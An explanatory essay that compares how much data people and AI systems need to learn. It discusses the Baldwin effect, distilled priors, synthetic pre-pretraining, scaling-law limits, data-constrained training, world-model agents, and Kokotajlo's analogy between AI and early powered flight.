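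Each connection has a gene with three possible forms: one makes the connection, one leaves it out, and one installs a switch that the organism can set during its life. An organism learns by trying random switch settings until it finds the correct combination of connections or has used its 1,000 trials. The population has 1,000 organisms. At the start, half of all genes install switches, and the other half make or omit a connection at random.

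An organism with ten correct genes and ten switches has 1,024 possible settings and a 62 per cent chance of finding the right one within 1,000 trials. An organism with 12 correct genes and eight switches will usually find it much sooner. Organisms that succeed early leave more offspring, up to 20 times as many as those that never succeed. Selection can therefore favour partly correct sets of genes, which would be worthless without learning. In the first generation, about one organism in 1,800 should find the right combination of connections, compared with one in a million if genes fixed every connection at random.

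The population found the target within a few dozen generations, after producing far fewer than a million organisms. Evolution without learning never found it. Biologists call this kind of guidance the Baldwin effect, after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, who proposed it in 1896. Nothing an organism learns enters its genes. *Evolution, Learning, and Instinct* describes two steps. First, a flexible ability to learn a behaviour spreads. Then evolution may replace learning with a fixed, instinctive mechanism, because learning takes time and energy and can involve dangerous mistakes.

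The second step was incomplete in the simulation. An organism with three switches left needs about eight trials to set them, which lowers its fitness by less than 1 per cent, so selection to replace the last few switches is weak. Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, argue that the simulation showed how easily selection favours an ability to learn, rather than showing a learned behaviour becoming innate.

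Learning also reduced the number of organisms needed, but not the number of trials. The first generation alone made nearly a million trials, about as many as there are combinations. Hinton and Nowlan point out that a trial takes much less time and fewer resources than producing a new organism. The saving is therefore large for an animal species, but smaller for a computer that has to simulate every trial.

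### Evolving networks that learn faster

Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, combined evolution with ordinary network training instead of the blind guessing used by Hinton and Nowlan's organisms. A network's starting parameters served as its genes. In each generation, 100 networks trained briefly on the same task, and the three that did best afterwards became parents. Offspring received slightly altered copies of their parents' starting parameters, whereas the genomic-bottleneck simulations wrote what a network had learned back into its genome.

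The task was to learn which attributes belong to which items, for example that a canary can fly and sing. A network with random starting parameters needed 1,597 passes through the data to master it. After 4,000 generations of selection, a network needed 148. Selection made the networks faster learners even though they never performed well after the brief training in each generation, and their error stayed flat or rose throughout.

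The evolved networks learned faster from the same examples, not from fewer examples. Evolving them also took a lot of computation. Training 100 networks for 100 passes in each of 4,000 generations takes 40 million passes, and each later network needs about 1,450 fewer. On a second task, balancing a pole, the evolved networks did no better than untrained ones, and Midler and Vazquez report no speed-up from further training.

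*eLife* published the study as a preprint with its reviews, and the editors judged the evidence incomplete. One reviewer objected that the offspring inherit every parameter, which no genome could store, and asked for a comparison with networks that go through repeated short training and random changes without selection, to show how much selection contributes. The other reviewer thought the method was largely a rediscovery of earlier ones. The networks also evolved on the same task they were tested on, whereas animals inherit brains that have to cope with many tasks.

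One of those earlier studies did use a range of tasks. In 2018 Chrisantha Fernando and colleagues at DeepMind evolved starting parameters and training settings that let networks learn new tasks of the same kind from a few examples. But in simple cases, meta-learning by gradually adjusting the parameters needed less data than evolution.

### When learning removes the need for instinct

If evolution and learning work together for long enough, one might expect evolution to build in more and more of what each generation has to learn. *Relocating Nonlinearity* (Le, 2026) tested this with genetic programming, which evolves short programs. Each program turned an input into a single number, and a separate learner predicted the answer from that number. The learner started from scratch for each program, so the next generation inherited none of its learning.

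In one problem, the answer is the product of four inputs, each either +1 or −1. A program that adds the inputs gives −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, and the correct answers for these sums alternate between +1 and −1. A learner that can treat each sum separately will therefore get every case right, even though the sum itself is useless as an answer. When Le used a random forest (a large set of simple decision rules whose predictions are averaged) as the learner, accuracy with it rose from 71 to 100 per cent over 100 generations. The accuracy of the best program on its own fell from 71 to 39 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

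Le followed 63 combinations of problem and learner. The program's own competence caught up in only four, and three of those had no separate learner to catch up with. In 44, the gap widened. Dividing the work between evolution and a learner was nevertheless very effective. On the version with six inputs, evolution alone never solved the problem in 30 runs, and a random forest given the raw inputs was right only 11 per cent of the time. Together they solved it in 19 of 30 runs.

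Le cites Giles Mayley's 1996 explanation that learning hides genetic differences from selection. If a good learner can make up for a poor program, the poor program leaves as many offspring as a good one. A learned skill should become innate only when having to learn it reduces the number of offspring enough to outweigh this effect. Slow learners in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation left fewer offspring, but Le's learners faced no penalty for learning. Animals do face one, so their genes should encode more of what they would otherwise have to learn than Le's programs did.

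These results fit the weaker version of Byrnes's claim about the cortex, in which experience provides most of the detail. They are also a reason not to assume that evolution has gradually encoded a skill in the genome just because people have practised it for a long time. But the results come from programs with no more than 30 parts, so they are weak evidence about brains.

### Distilling a prior into a network

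Researchers who already know which prior they want can skip simulated evolution. McCoy and Griffiths describe a way to do this in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2023; published in *Nature Communications* in 2025). They started from a Bayesian model, which gives every hypothesis an initial probability and updates these probabilities as evidence arrives. Such models can learn from very few examples, but become impractical when the data are as complicated as ordinary English.

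The model's hypotheses were formal languages, sets of strings that follow an exact rule. For example, the rule "one or more copies of AB" allows AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. McCoy and Griffiths transferred its prior in three steps:

1. They defined the prior by listing basic operations, such as joining two pieces, repeating a piece or choosing between pieces. The model combines these at random to make languages, and the more operations a language needs, the lower its probability.
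2. They drew thousands of languages from this prior and generated strings from each.
3. They trained a network by meta-learning, with each language as one task. This adjusted the network's starting parameters so that, after brief training on some of a language's strings, it would do better on others.

The network acquired the prior by training on about 25,000 languages in which simple rules were common, not from an explicit formula. This training adjusted its starting parameters to suit those languages.

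McCoy and Griffiths then tested it on 56 languages kept out of this training. An ordinary network of the same design needed about ten times as many examples as the Bayesian model to reach a given score, but the network with the distilled prior needed only about as many. It was also much faster than the Bayesian model, taking at most two and a half minutes to learn a language instead of between one minute and seven days.

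The network could also learn from 8.5 million words of parents' speech to children, which would have been impractical for the Bayesian model. It handled some aspects of English better than an ordinary network, including recursion, in which a phrase contains another phrase of the same kind.

*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) argues that the network did not receive a prior. In a Bayesian model, the prior penalizes complicated hypotheses throughout learning. The network only has a favourable starting point, and nothing in its later training favours simple rules. McCoy and Griffiths stopped that training after 6 to 15 passes through the examples. When Well and colleagues let it run for 55 passes, the network increasingly memorized its examples and did worse on new strings.

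A favourable starting point is still a prior in the broad sense, but the experiment with longer training shows that the network can lose this kind of prior if it keeps training on the same data.

Well and colleagues also object that the score covers only the 25 most frequent strings in each language. They examined a language in which some number of As must be followed by the same number of Bs. The network scored 0.68 out of 1 after 10 training strings, 0.84 after 100 and a perfect 1 after 1,000. But the longest of those 1,000 strings had only 16 As, and the network went wrong on every string with more than 38. Training on 100,000 strings raised this limit only to 45. The Bayesian model had learned the exact rule, which works for any length.

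The network extended the pattern to strings more than twice as long as any in its training, so it had learned more than a list of examples. However, a person who understands the rule can check a string of 50 As by counting. The tenfold saving therefore applies to learning the common strings of a language, but perhaps not to learning its rule.

### Synthetic training before text

Language models are much larger than McCoy and Griffiths's network, and meta-learning on that scale would take a lot of compute. A simpler approach is to train the model on artificial sequences first and then on ordinary text. The artificial sequences contain no facts or English words, so anything the model carries over to text must be a more general way of processing sequences.

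In 2025 Michael Hu and colleagues at New York University trained language models on formal languages before training them on English. The most useful formal language consisted of several kinds of brackets, in which every opening bracket needs a closing one of the same kind, often much later. To predict such a sequence, a model has to keep track of several unfinished pairs at once, much as a reader has to remember the subject of a long sentence until the verb arrives. A model with a billion parameters that started with brackets reached the same error on English as one trained only on English, with about a third fewer training tokens in total. Starting with extra English instead was less effective.

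*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) reports a similar result with sequences that look even less like language. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that change step by step, following a rule based on each cell's neighbours. The researchers generated each sequence with a different random rule, so a model had to infer the rule from earlier steps to predict the next one. They used data compression to filter out sequences that were too simple or too random.

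After about 160 million tokens of this, the models trained normally on web text, mathematics or computer code. They reached a given level of performance 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as models without the synthetic stage. Their perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token, was up to 6 per cent lower. Starting instead with 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary web text, ten times as much data, helped less. The benefit mostly disappeared when the researchers reset the models' attention layers, the parts that relate each token to earlier ones. The models had apparently learned how to find and use patterns in their input.

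This resembles what Karpathy wants from pretraining, the procedures without the memorized knowledge. But if each training step uses new text, training 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast saves only 29 to 38 per cent of the text. Perplexity may understate the benefit, because predicting web pages depends heavily on vocabulary and facts, which a model cannot learn from cellular automata. Testing a model's grammar after training it on only as much language as a child receives would be more relevant to how children learn. A much larger saving on that test would be strong evidence that general priors matter.

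### A prior for small tables

Artificial priors have worked best on tables of data, such as hospital records of patients and their diagnoses. In 2025 Noah Hollmann, Frank Hutter and colleagues described a new version of TabPFN, a transformer that predicts the missing column of a table. They trained it on about 130 million synthetic tables. A program made each table by drawing a random network of causes and effects, generating values from it, and adding complications such as missing entries. The program favoured networks with fewer causes, much as McCoy and Griffiths's prior favours simpler languages.

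TabPFN takes an entire new table as input and learns from it in context. On tables with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns, it beat the strongest existing methods. In classification tasks, it did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of those methods did after four hours of tuning. According to the University of Freiburg, where the researchers developed it, TabPFN needs half as much data to match the accuracy of the best earlier model.

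TabPFN thus learns efficiently from small real datasets after training only on synthetic ones. Earlier models already had good priors for tables, so halving their data requirement is a considerable achievement. But tables of numbers are a very restricted kind of problem, and a random generator can imitate them much more easily than a conversation or a busy street.

### How much the priors save, and who supplied them

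These savings are small compared with the difference in data between people and language models. Qwen 3's training text contained about 135,000 times as many words as Patel estimates an adult receives. Covering that ratio would take about 25 separate savings as large as the best one from cellular automata, or five tenfold savings like the one on formal languages, and the savings would have to multiply in full. That is unlikely, because training on brackets and training on automata seem to build overlapping skills.

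The formula for a finite list of hypotheses may explain why the savings differ so much. When there is a lot to learn, a prior must supply about nine-tenths of the bits to cut the data needed tenfold, and about a third of them to cut it by a third. McCoy and Griffiths tested their network on rules much like those it had practised on, so its prior could supply most of what it needed. Training on brackets can supply much less of what a model needs to predict English. This calculation is only a rough guide, because language models don't choose from a finite list.

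In all of these cases, the designers supplied knowledge that evolution would have had to find. McCoy and Griffiths built their languages from operations they chose partly because similar patterns occur in human languages. Hollmann and colleagues decided what a plausible table looks like. The cellular automata required the least knowledge of the subject, but the researchers still chose how complex the sequences should be. Even Hinton and Nowlan's organisms were given the ability to recognize the correct combination when they found it, which Hinton and Nowlan note would have had to evolve first.

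McCoy and Griffiths's experiment shows that a neural network can hold a useful prior, but it leaves open how evolution might have produced one. They do not claim that people acquired their priors through meta-learning. Griffiths and colleagues write that rapid learning across neural networks tends to appear after training on data generated by symbolic systems, such as grammars and programming languages, although human experience is full of such data too.

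For someone building an AI system, the origin of a prior matters less than whether it works. Designers can write a generator for brackets in a few lines, which takes far less work than running 4,000 generations of selection. They can also copy priors that evolved in animals. Midler and Vazquez cite an experiment in which a simulated worm learned to swim from less data when its network used the wiring of *C. elegans*. Both methods require designers to know what the prior is. Biologists have mapped the worm's wiring, but nobody has a comparable description of what a human infant's brain contains at birth.

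## How far size and computation can replace data

The brain may need little data because it is very large. Bigger networks generally reach a given level of performance from less data, and the brain is bigger than any network in use. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel puts the brain at 100 trillion synapses and frontier models at roughly 5 trillion parameters. Knoche thinks biology explains this difference in size. A developer with a fixed amount of computation must split it between a larger network and more data. An animal's lifespan limits its data, so a bigger brain may be the more efficient way to learn more. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, whose work is described below, recommend about 20 tokens of text for every parameter, whereas on Patel's figures a person hears or reads one word for every 500,000 synapses.

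Some very small brains also learn quickly. A honeybee has about a million neurons, yet it can learn in a few visits which colour of flower offers nectar. Evolution has prepared bees for this task, so they show that a small brain with strong priors can learn from little data, but not whether greater size can replace data.

### The most that size can save

A scaling law predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of data it trains on. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 language models and fitted this formula to the results:

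L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the average error in predicting the next token. N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. E is the error any model would have, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A/N^α is the error due to limited model size, and B/D^β is the error due to limited data. Enlarging the model reduces the size term but not the data term.

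Suppose a developer has divided the available computation in the best possible way. Training takes computation roughly in proportion to N × D. At the best division, raising N by 1 per cent must therefore lower the loss by as much as raising D by 1 per cent, which means that

αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

The size term is then β/α times the data term, and together they come to (1 + β/α)B/D^β. If N now grows without limit, the size term disappears. The developer can cut the data to a smaller amount, D′, until the data term alone equals the old total:

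B/D′^β = (1 + β/α)B/D^β, so D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β).

With Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, a larger model can reduce the data needed by at most about 8.5-fold. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues found problems with the original fit and corrected the exponents to about 0.35 and 0.37, which lowers the maximum to about 7-fold. A model only 20 times larger, which is the brain's relative size by Patel's figures, would reduce the data needed by a little over fourfold.

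Patel rounds the limit to a factor of ten. Since people need thousands to millions of times less data than models, he concludes that people are on a different scaling curve. A synapse may be equivalent to many parameters, because David Beniaguev and colleagues found in 2021 that imitating a single cortical neuron took an artificial network of five to eight layers. This doesn't affect Patel's argument, since the formula gives the same limit even for an infinitely large brain.

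Patel also says that different constants would not change the nature of the result, but this is true only if the exponents stay close to the fitted ones. When α and β are equal, the limit is 2^(1/β), which is about 1,000 if both are 0.1 and about a million if both are 0.05.

The maximum saving also depends on how the original model was trained. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) points out that developers usually train a smaller model on more text than would make the best use of training computation, because smaller models are cheaper to run afterwards. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens. For that model, the formula gives a maximum saving of about 55-fold with the original constants and 170-fold with the corrected ones, so a model of unlimited size would need between 90 billion and 270 billion tokens to reach the same loss. This is still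 about 450 to 1,400 times Patel's estimate for an adult, but far less than the original 75,000 times.

A more basic objection is that people never reach a language model's loss. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse at predicting the next token than even quite small language models. The scaling law compares how much data models need to reach the same loss, so people can't be placed on any of its curves. The law still gives good reason to doubt that enlarging existing models would be enough for them to learn from only as much text as a person encounters.

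### Training on the same text again

Hoffmann and colleagues' formula describes training in which a model sees each piece of text about once. Developers increasingly have reason to train on the same text more than once. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that each year web text grows by 3 per cent, while the computation spent on pretraining grows fourfold.

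A model can also be trained on the same text more than once. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarizes a 2023 study by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, which found that up to about four passes were almost as good as new text. Further passes helped noticeably until about the sixteenth, and the benefit ended at about 40. Four passes over a quarter of the text therefore work almost as well as one pass over all of it, and take the same computation. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) notes that training for longer can even make a model worse on new text, because it overfits, or memorizes details that don't recur elsewhere.

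When data are limited, a larger model does better only with a suitable training method. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models of different sizes on 100 million tokens. After one pass through the data, a model with 1.4 billion parameters had a loss of 5.30, worse than the 4.87 of a model one-twentieth its size. With much stronger weight decay and more passes (16 for the large model, 32 for the small one), the large model's loss fell to 3.34 and the small one's to 3.62. Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step, so a parameter stays large only if fitting the data keeps offsetting the shrinkage.

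Kim and colleagues found that their largest models needed about 30 times the usual weight decay. They then trained ensembles, which are groups of models that start from different random points and have their predictions averaged. Several medium-sized models eventually did better than one large model with the same total number of parameters, perhaps because each learned different patterns in the text. From these results, the researchers estimated that an infinite ensemble of infinitely large models would need 5.17 times less data than ordinary training with repeated passes.

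Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reports a larger saving in data, from a contest that limits training data to 100 million tokens but does not limit computation. Q Labs says its ensemble matched an ordinary model trained on a billion tokens. Xu and colleagues tested a method that needs less computation, which trains the model on each example and on a second copy with some of the tokens hidden.

The table gives the measured or claimed savings. "Usual size" means one parameter for every 20 tokens of different text.

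| Method | Reduction in data | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Four passes instead of one | about 4-fold | almost none |
| Strong weight decay, one model of 1.4 billion parameters | 2.1-fold | 140 times the usual size, 8 passes |
| Ensemble of five models of that size | 3.75-fold | 700 times the usual size, about 16 passes |
| Hidden tokens, added to strong weight decay | about 1.3-fold | a second run through the network for each example |
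| Q Labs' ensemble | 10-fold, by its own account | 3,600 times the usual size |

The methods have different baselines, so their savings can't be multiplied together. The five-model ensemble took roughly 11,000 times as much computation as one pass with a single model of the usual size. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) notes that the best results may require too many sequential training steps to be practical under a deadline.

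The finished model doesn't have to stay large, though. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight models write new text, then trained one model, the same size as each member, on this text and the original data. It kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's improvement. Large size therefore seems to matter more during learning than afterwards.

The same researchers tested whether these methods also help when a pretrained model is trained further, the case Patel emphasizes. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6 per cent on three mathematics tests, while a single model trained on 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2. However, the larger run used another team's settings, and better settings and repeated passes over the data had already raised a single model's score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6 to 35.8. The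 ensemble therefore accounts for only part of the nearly 18-fold reduction in data.

These experiments also cast doubt on the formula behind Patel's limit. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, extra text helps a small model as much as a large one, but Xu and colleagues found that large models benefited more. They fitted a formula in which size and data interact, and its typical error was less than a third of the old formula's. If we repeat the derivation above with their constants, starting from the same kind of balance between size and data, unlimited parameters reduce the data needed by a factor of only about 2.5, which makes size look like an even weaker explanation.

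No experiment has come near the brain's ratio of half a million synapses per word. Xu and colleagues used at most 14 parameters per token of unique text, and Q Labs' ensemble had 180. Extrapolating either formula that far is little more than a guess.

### Generating more text and thinking longer

Developers can also use computation to make new training text from existing text. In 2025 Zitong Yang and colleagues described a method called synthetic bootstrapped pretraining. A program finds pairs of related documents in the training text, and a model learns to write one document of each pair when given the other. The model then writes many new documents, which the researchers mix into the training text. A new document may present an existing document's idea from a different angle, so a model trained on the mixture can learn what related documents have in common.

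Tests of the method used models with 3 billion and 6 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens. On question-answering tests, the method produced up to about 60 per cent of the improvement that came from 20 times as much original text. If scores rise by the same amount each time the text doubles, this is equivalent to having about six times as much text. The method requires computation to find pairs of documents, train the model that writes new ones, and generate them. The program that found the pairs also relied on a model trained on other data, so the saving in data depends partly on that other data.

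A model can also do more computation on each word without adding parameters. An ordinary transformer passes its input through a stack of layers, each with its own parameters. In *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser (2026) instead applied one layer 16 or 24 times. With 10 million words of training text, this raised the average score on three language tests from 45.1 to 45.8 per cent, using about 15 times as much computation. With 100 million words, the average rose from 63.5 to 63.9 per cent, using between five and six times as much.

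These gains are small, but an ordinary model did worse when the extra computation was used for more passes through the text. Its average fell to 41.5 per cent after 146 passes through 10 million words, and to 56.7 per cent after 50 passes through 100 million.

Gülbahar and colleagues also found that the best size depended on the test. As ordinary models grew, their grammar scores levelled off fairly early, while their scores for knowledge about everyday concepts kept rising over more of the range. The researchers suggest that larger models have more room to store associations. If so, the brain's size may be a better explanation for how much people remember than for how they learn grammatical rules from so few examples. However, the researchers did not retune the training settings for every size, and Kim and colleagues' results show how much retuning can matter.

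### Practising in a world model

An agent that learns a world model can practise without collecting new data, as EfficientZero did on Atari games. Danijar Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap extended this to a much more complicated game in 2025 with Dreamer 4, which learned to play Minecraft entirely from recordings. Minecraft players dig up materials and turn them into tools, and finding a diamond requires a long series of steps, including making a wooden pickaxe, then a stone one, then an iron one.

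Dreamer 4 trained on about 2,500 hours of play by people whom OpenAI had paid to record their screens, keystrokes and mouse movements. Its training had three stages:

1. A large transformer learned to predict the next video frames from the previous ones and the player's actions. This was the world model.
2. The agent learned to imitate the human players. It also learned to predict rewards from labels marking events such as obtaining a new tool.
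3. The agent practised inside the world model. It chose actions, the world model generated what would follow, and reinforcement learning improved its choices.

The agent didn't play the real game until the researchers tested it. It was the first to obtain diamonds after training only on recorded data, and it did better than an earlier OpenAI agent that had used about 100 times as much data. When the researchers gave the world model the player's keystrokes and mouse movements for only 100 of the 2,500 hours of video, it still learned to predict the effects of most actions. If this holds outside games, a robot could learn much of what it needs by watching, and then use a little experience of its own to connect what it has seen with its movements.

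Dreamer 4 still found a diamond in only 0.7 per cent of its hour-long attempts, though it made an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent. Its world model's memory covered only about ten seconds of play, and its predictions of what the player was carrying were sometimes wrong. The 2,500 hours of recordings, about five months of waking life, also came from people who knew how to play, so they contained those people's priors about what was worth doing, much as head-camera video contains a child's. An earlier version, DreamerV3, found diamonds without any human recordings, but needed up to 100 million actions in the real game, or about two months of non-stop play at Minecraft's normal speed.

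Byrnes doubts that imagined practice explains much of the human advantage. AlphaZero, a program for chess and other board games, played 40 million games against itself, and he would still count those games even if most had taken place inside a world model. A person playing chess in their head pays little attention to anything else, so imagined games take up time just as real ones do. He thinks such methods are useful to an engineer who is short of data but irrelevant to a comparison with people.

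Sleep is a partial exception. Sleeping rats replay the brain activity of an earlier run through a maze, at up to about 20 times the original speed. If replay at that speed filled all eight hours of a person's sleep, it would add ten passes through the day's 16 waking hours. Replay happens in short bursts, so the number must be much lower. Ten repetitions could usefully reduce the amount of data needed, but the experiments with repeated text suggest that they would not reduce it a hundredfold.

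### A cheaper algorithm or a larger bill

Byrnes expects the brain's learning algorithm, once researchers discover it, to need far less computation than existing ones. He guesses that a single gaming graphics card would be enough both to train and to run an AI system as capable as a person. He doubts that the brain is something like an enormous language model whose size explains its sample efficiency, though he accepts that it could be. He thinks the differences are too great, because the brain keeps learning throughout life, plans with a model of the world, and has circuits that look nothing like the layers of a transformer.

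Knoche expects developers to close most of the gap with methods that already exist in some form, such as world models, replay, synthetic data and larger networks. Most of these save data by using more computation, though he notes exceptions such as training on cellular automata before text, which saved both. He thinks training a system with general human-level abilities will take at least 1,000 times more computation than the best consumer graphics card could provide.

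For known methods, the experiments support Knoche. Repeating text a few times reduces the data needed with almost no extra computation, but the larger savings from ensembles require thousands of times more computation. We can't infer much from these experiments about an algorithm that nobody has found, and the brain is some evidence that one requiring less computation exists. In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith estimated that 10^15 operations a second would probably be enough to match what the brain does, with a plausible range from 10^13 to 10^17. At 10^15, a brain performs about 6 × 10^23 operations in 18 years. Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, over 60 times as many.

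On that estimate, a person learns with less data and less computation. At the top of Carlsmith's range, though, the brain would use more computation than the model did. A powerful gaming card manages roughly 10^14 operations a second, so Byrnes's guess can be right only if the true figure is towards the bottom of the range. The comparison also leaves out whatever evolution contributed. If the brain starts with good priors, its learning algorithm might need more computation without them.

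Investors are now funding the search for better learning methods. The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* reports that Flapping Airplanes has raised $180 million to build systems that learn from much less data. The company estimates that people are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more data-efficient than current models. It is considering new loss functions and perhaps a replacement for gradient descent, the usual step-by-step training method. Jerry Tworek, a former senior OpenAI researcher, has founded Core Automation and is seeking between $500 million and $1 billion to build models that need 100 times less data and keep learning from experience.

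These numbers are an estimate of the problem and a target, and The Decoder gives no experimental results from either company. Q Labs has reported a measured saving, but it is only tenfold and comes from a small contest. Even if Core Automation's hundredfold target were met for Qwen 3, the model would still need more than 1,000 times as many words as an adult receives.

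## The comparison with birds and planes

Companies looking for better learning methods assume that AI would benefit greatly from learning as people do. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, argued that AI may become very powerful without learning this way, just as aircraft became useful without flying as birds do. He was writing about how soon to expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

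He was attacking a common argument that such AI must be far off. People who make this argument pick some property of the brain, such as its sample efficiency, and point out that nobody knows how to give it to a machine and that evolution took a very long time to produce it.

### Why a complicated brain proves little

Kokotajlo asks readers to suppose that a simple neural network would be enough if it were ten times the size of a human brain and trained for ten times as long. He then asks whether the human brain would look any simpler in that world, and gives five reasons why it would not:

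1. Evolved things are usually complicated and hard to understand, even when a simple machine can do the same job.
2. A brain ten times larger would use ten times the energy, make it harder to move around and cause trouble at birth. Circuits that get more out of fewer neurons are therefore valuable to an animal.
3. A childhood ten times longer would give predators and accidents more time to kill the animal, so it is better to inherit some behaviour than to learn it all.
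4. Evolution tries out millions of individuals over millions of generations anyway, so fine-tuning costs it nothing extra.
5. An animal with a capable but blank brain would have no reason to survive and breed. Much of the brain's innate structure may be there to give it suitable goals, not to make it more capable.

The second reason is easy to check. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, roughly a fifth of what the body uses at rest. A 200-watt brain would use twice as much power as the whole body now uses at rest.

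The argument can be put in terms of probability. Let C be the observation that the brain is complicated, and let H and E be the hypotheses that powerful AI is hard or easy to build. By Bayes' rule,

P(H|C) / P(E|C) = [P(C|H) / P(C|E)] × [P(H) / P(E)].

If evolution would have produced a complicated brain in either case, the first ratio on the right is close to 1, and observing the brain's complexity hardly changes the odds. Natural selection also favours animals that learn from little data, whether or not a machine would need to, so the fact that people learn this way is weak evidence about how hard AI is to build. This argument doesn't apply to evidence from experiments on networks themselves, such as those on scaling laws and in the BabyLM contest.

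The fifth reason fits Byrnes's view that innate circuits mainly supply drives and training signals, though Kokotajlo offers it only as a possibility.

He accepts that an appeal to a property of the brain can succeed if it shows both that powerful AI probably needs the property and that engineers won't find it fairly soon after they can train a network as big as a human brain for as long as a human lifetime. He calls that point the human-brain-human-lifetime milestone.

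### Engines and bird muscle

For flight, Kokotajlo's equivalent milestone is an engine that matches the power-to-weight ratio of a bird's muscles. He guessed that this ratio was the key variable before he had any data. His assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, then collected figures for historical engines, and the first powered flights did come at about the time engines reached the ratio of bird muscle.

The data are rough. Nanjajjar could not find the power or weight of many engines, most of the steam figures include the weight of the whole locomotive, and the figure for muscle comes from one species of bird. Kokotajlo doubts that better data would change the overall pattern much.

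There is a good physical reason to care about this ratio. The power an aircraft needs for level flight is

P = Wv / (ηR),

where W is its weight, v is its speed, R is the ratio of lift to drag, and η is the share of the engine's power that the propeller turns into useful thrust. A light, strong engine lets a builder succeed with a poor wing (low R) and a poor propeller (low η). Kokotajlo expects computing power to help AI researchers in the same way. He doesn't claim that a failed design will start working if someone enlarges it, and says that Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would not have flown even with an engine 100 times as powerful. His claim is that more designs will work, so it becomes easier to find one.

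Matching bird muscle is still only an approximate threshold. For aircraft of the same shape, the speed needed to stay up and the power needed per kilogram both grow with the sixth root of weight. The Wright brothers' Flyer weighed about 340 kilograms with its pilot, so it would have needed about twice as much power per kilogram as a similarly shaped bird of 5 kilograms. The output of bird muscle also varies. It produces about 100 watts per kilogram in steady flight, but nearly 400 when a quail takes off.

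Engines were improving quickly enough that these differences shift the date by years rather than generations. The engineer Octave Chanute gave figures when he introduced a talk by Wilbur Wright in 1901, published as *Some Aeronautical Experiments*. They make up the first four rows of this table:

| Engine | Pounds per horsepower | Watts per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| Locomotive, about 1886 | 200 | 8 |
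| Marine steam engine, about 1886 | 60 | 27 |
| Lightest steam engines, 1901 | 10 | 160 |
| Lightest petrol engines, 1901 | 12.5 to 15 | 110 to 130 |
| Wright Flyer, 1903 | 15 | 110 |
| Samuel Langley's Aerodrome, 1903 | 4 | 410 |

Chanute said that engineers had long seen the lack of a light engine as the great obstacle to flight, which supports Kokotajlo's choice of variable.

### What the Wright brothers had to work out

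By the time of the talk, Wilbur Wright thought other people had largely solved the problems of wings and engines. In *Some Aeronautical Experiments* he describes an 8,000-pound machine, evidently the one Hiram Maxim tested in England in 1894, that could lift itself and keep up a speed of 30 to 40 miles an hour. It failed because nobody could balance and steer it. Wright expected the age of flying machines to arrive as soon as someone solved that problem.

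Wilbur and Orville Wright therefore began by working on control. Otto Lilienthal, the leading glider pilot of the 1890s, steered by shifting his body, and he died in a crash in 1896. According to Invention & Technology's *The Wright Brothers How They Flew*, the brothers concluded that this method was inferior and could be fatal.

The Wright brothers took part of their solution from birds. In *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute* (1900), Wilbur wrote that the buzzard shows how much skill can do without a motor, and he believed that buzzards recover their balance by twisting the tips of their wings. *The Wrights* says that he saw how to make a wing do this while absent-mindedly twisting a box for a bicycle tube. At Kitty Hawk, where the brothers tested their gliders, at least a hundred large soaring birds lived within half a mile of the camp, and Wilbur reported that watching them had settled some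 disputed questions. Orville, however, later compared learning to fly from birds to learning magic from a magician, since an observer notices the trick only after finding out what to look for.

The Wright brothers could not learn from birds how much lift a given wing would produce. Their glider of 1901 produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated. *The Wrights* attributes the shortfall to Lilienthal's data, but much of the error came from a constant in the standard formula for lift, which engineers had taken to be 0.005 since the eighteenth century. The brothers found that it should be about 0.0033. They built a wind tunnel, tested some 200 small wings and used the results to design the much better glider of 1902. They then spent months calculating the shape of their propellers.

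This work reduced the engine power they needed. They asked manufacturers for an engine that produced 8 horsepower and weighed no more than 200 pounds. That is about 66 watts per kilogram, well below what the best engines already offered. Nobody would supply one, so they had their own built.

Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had an engine almost four times as powerful for its weight as the Wrights'. His Aerodrome fell into the Potomac on both of its launches in late 1903. He blamed the launching apparatus, but Flight (1909), a British magazine, expressed doubt that the aircraft would have kept its balance even after a clean launch.

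Early flights also suggest that power could make up for poor design. In November 1906 Alberto Santos-Dumont flew 220 metres near Paris in a crude machine resembling a box kite. Its engine produced about 50 horsepower, while the Wrights had flown with 12. Someone would therefore probably have flown within a few years even without the Wrights, although news of their gliders had reached Europe by 1906.

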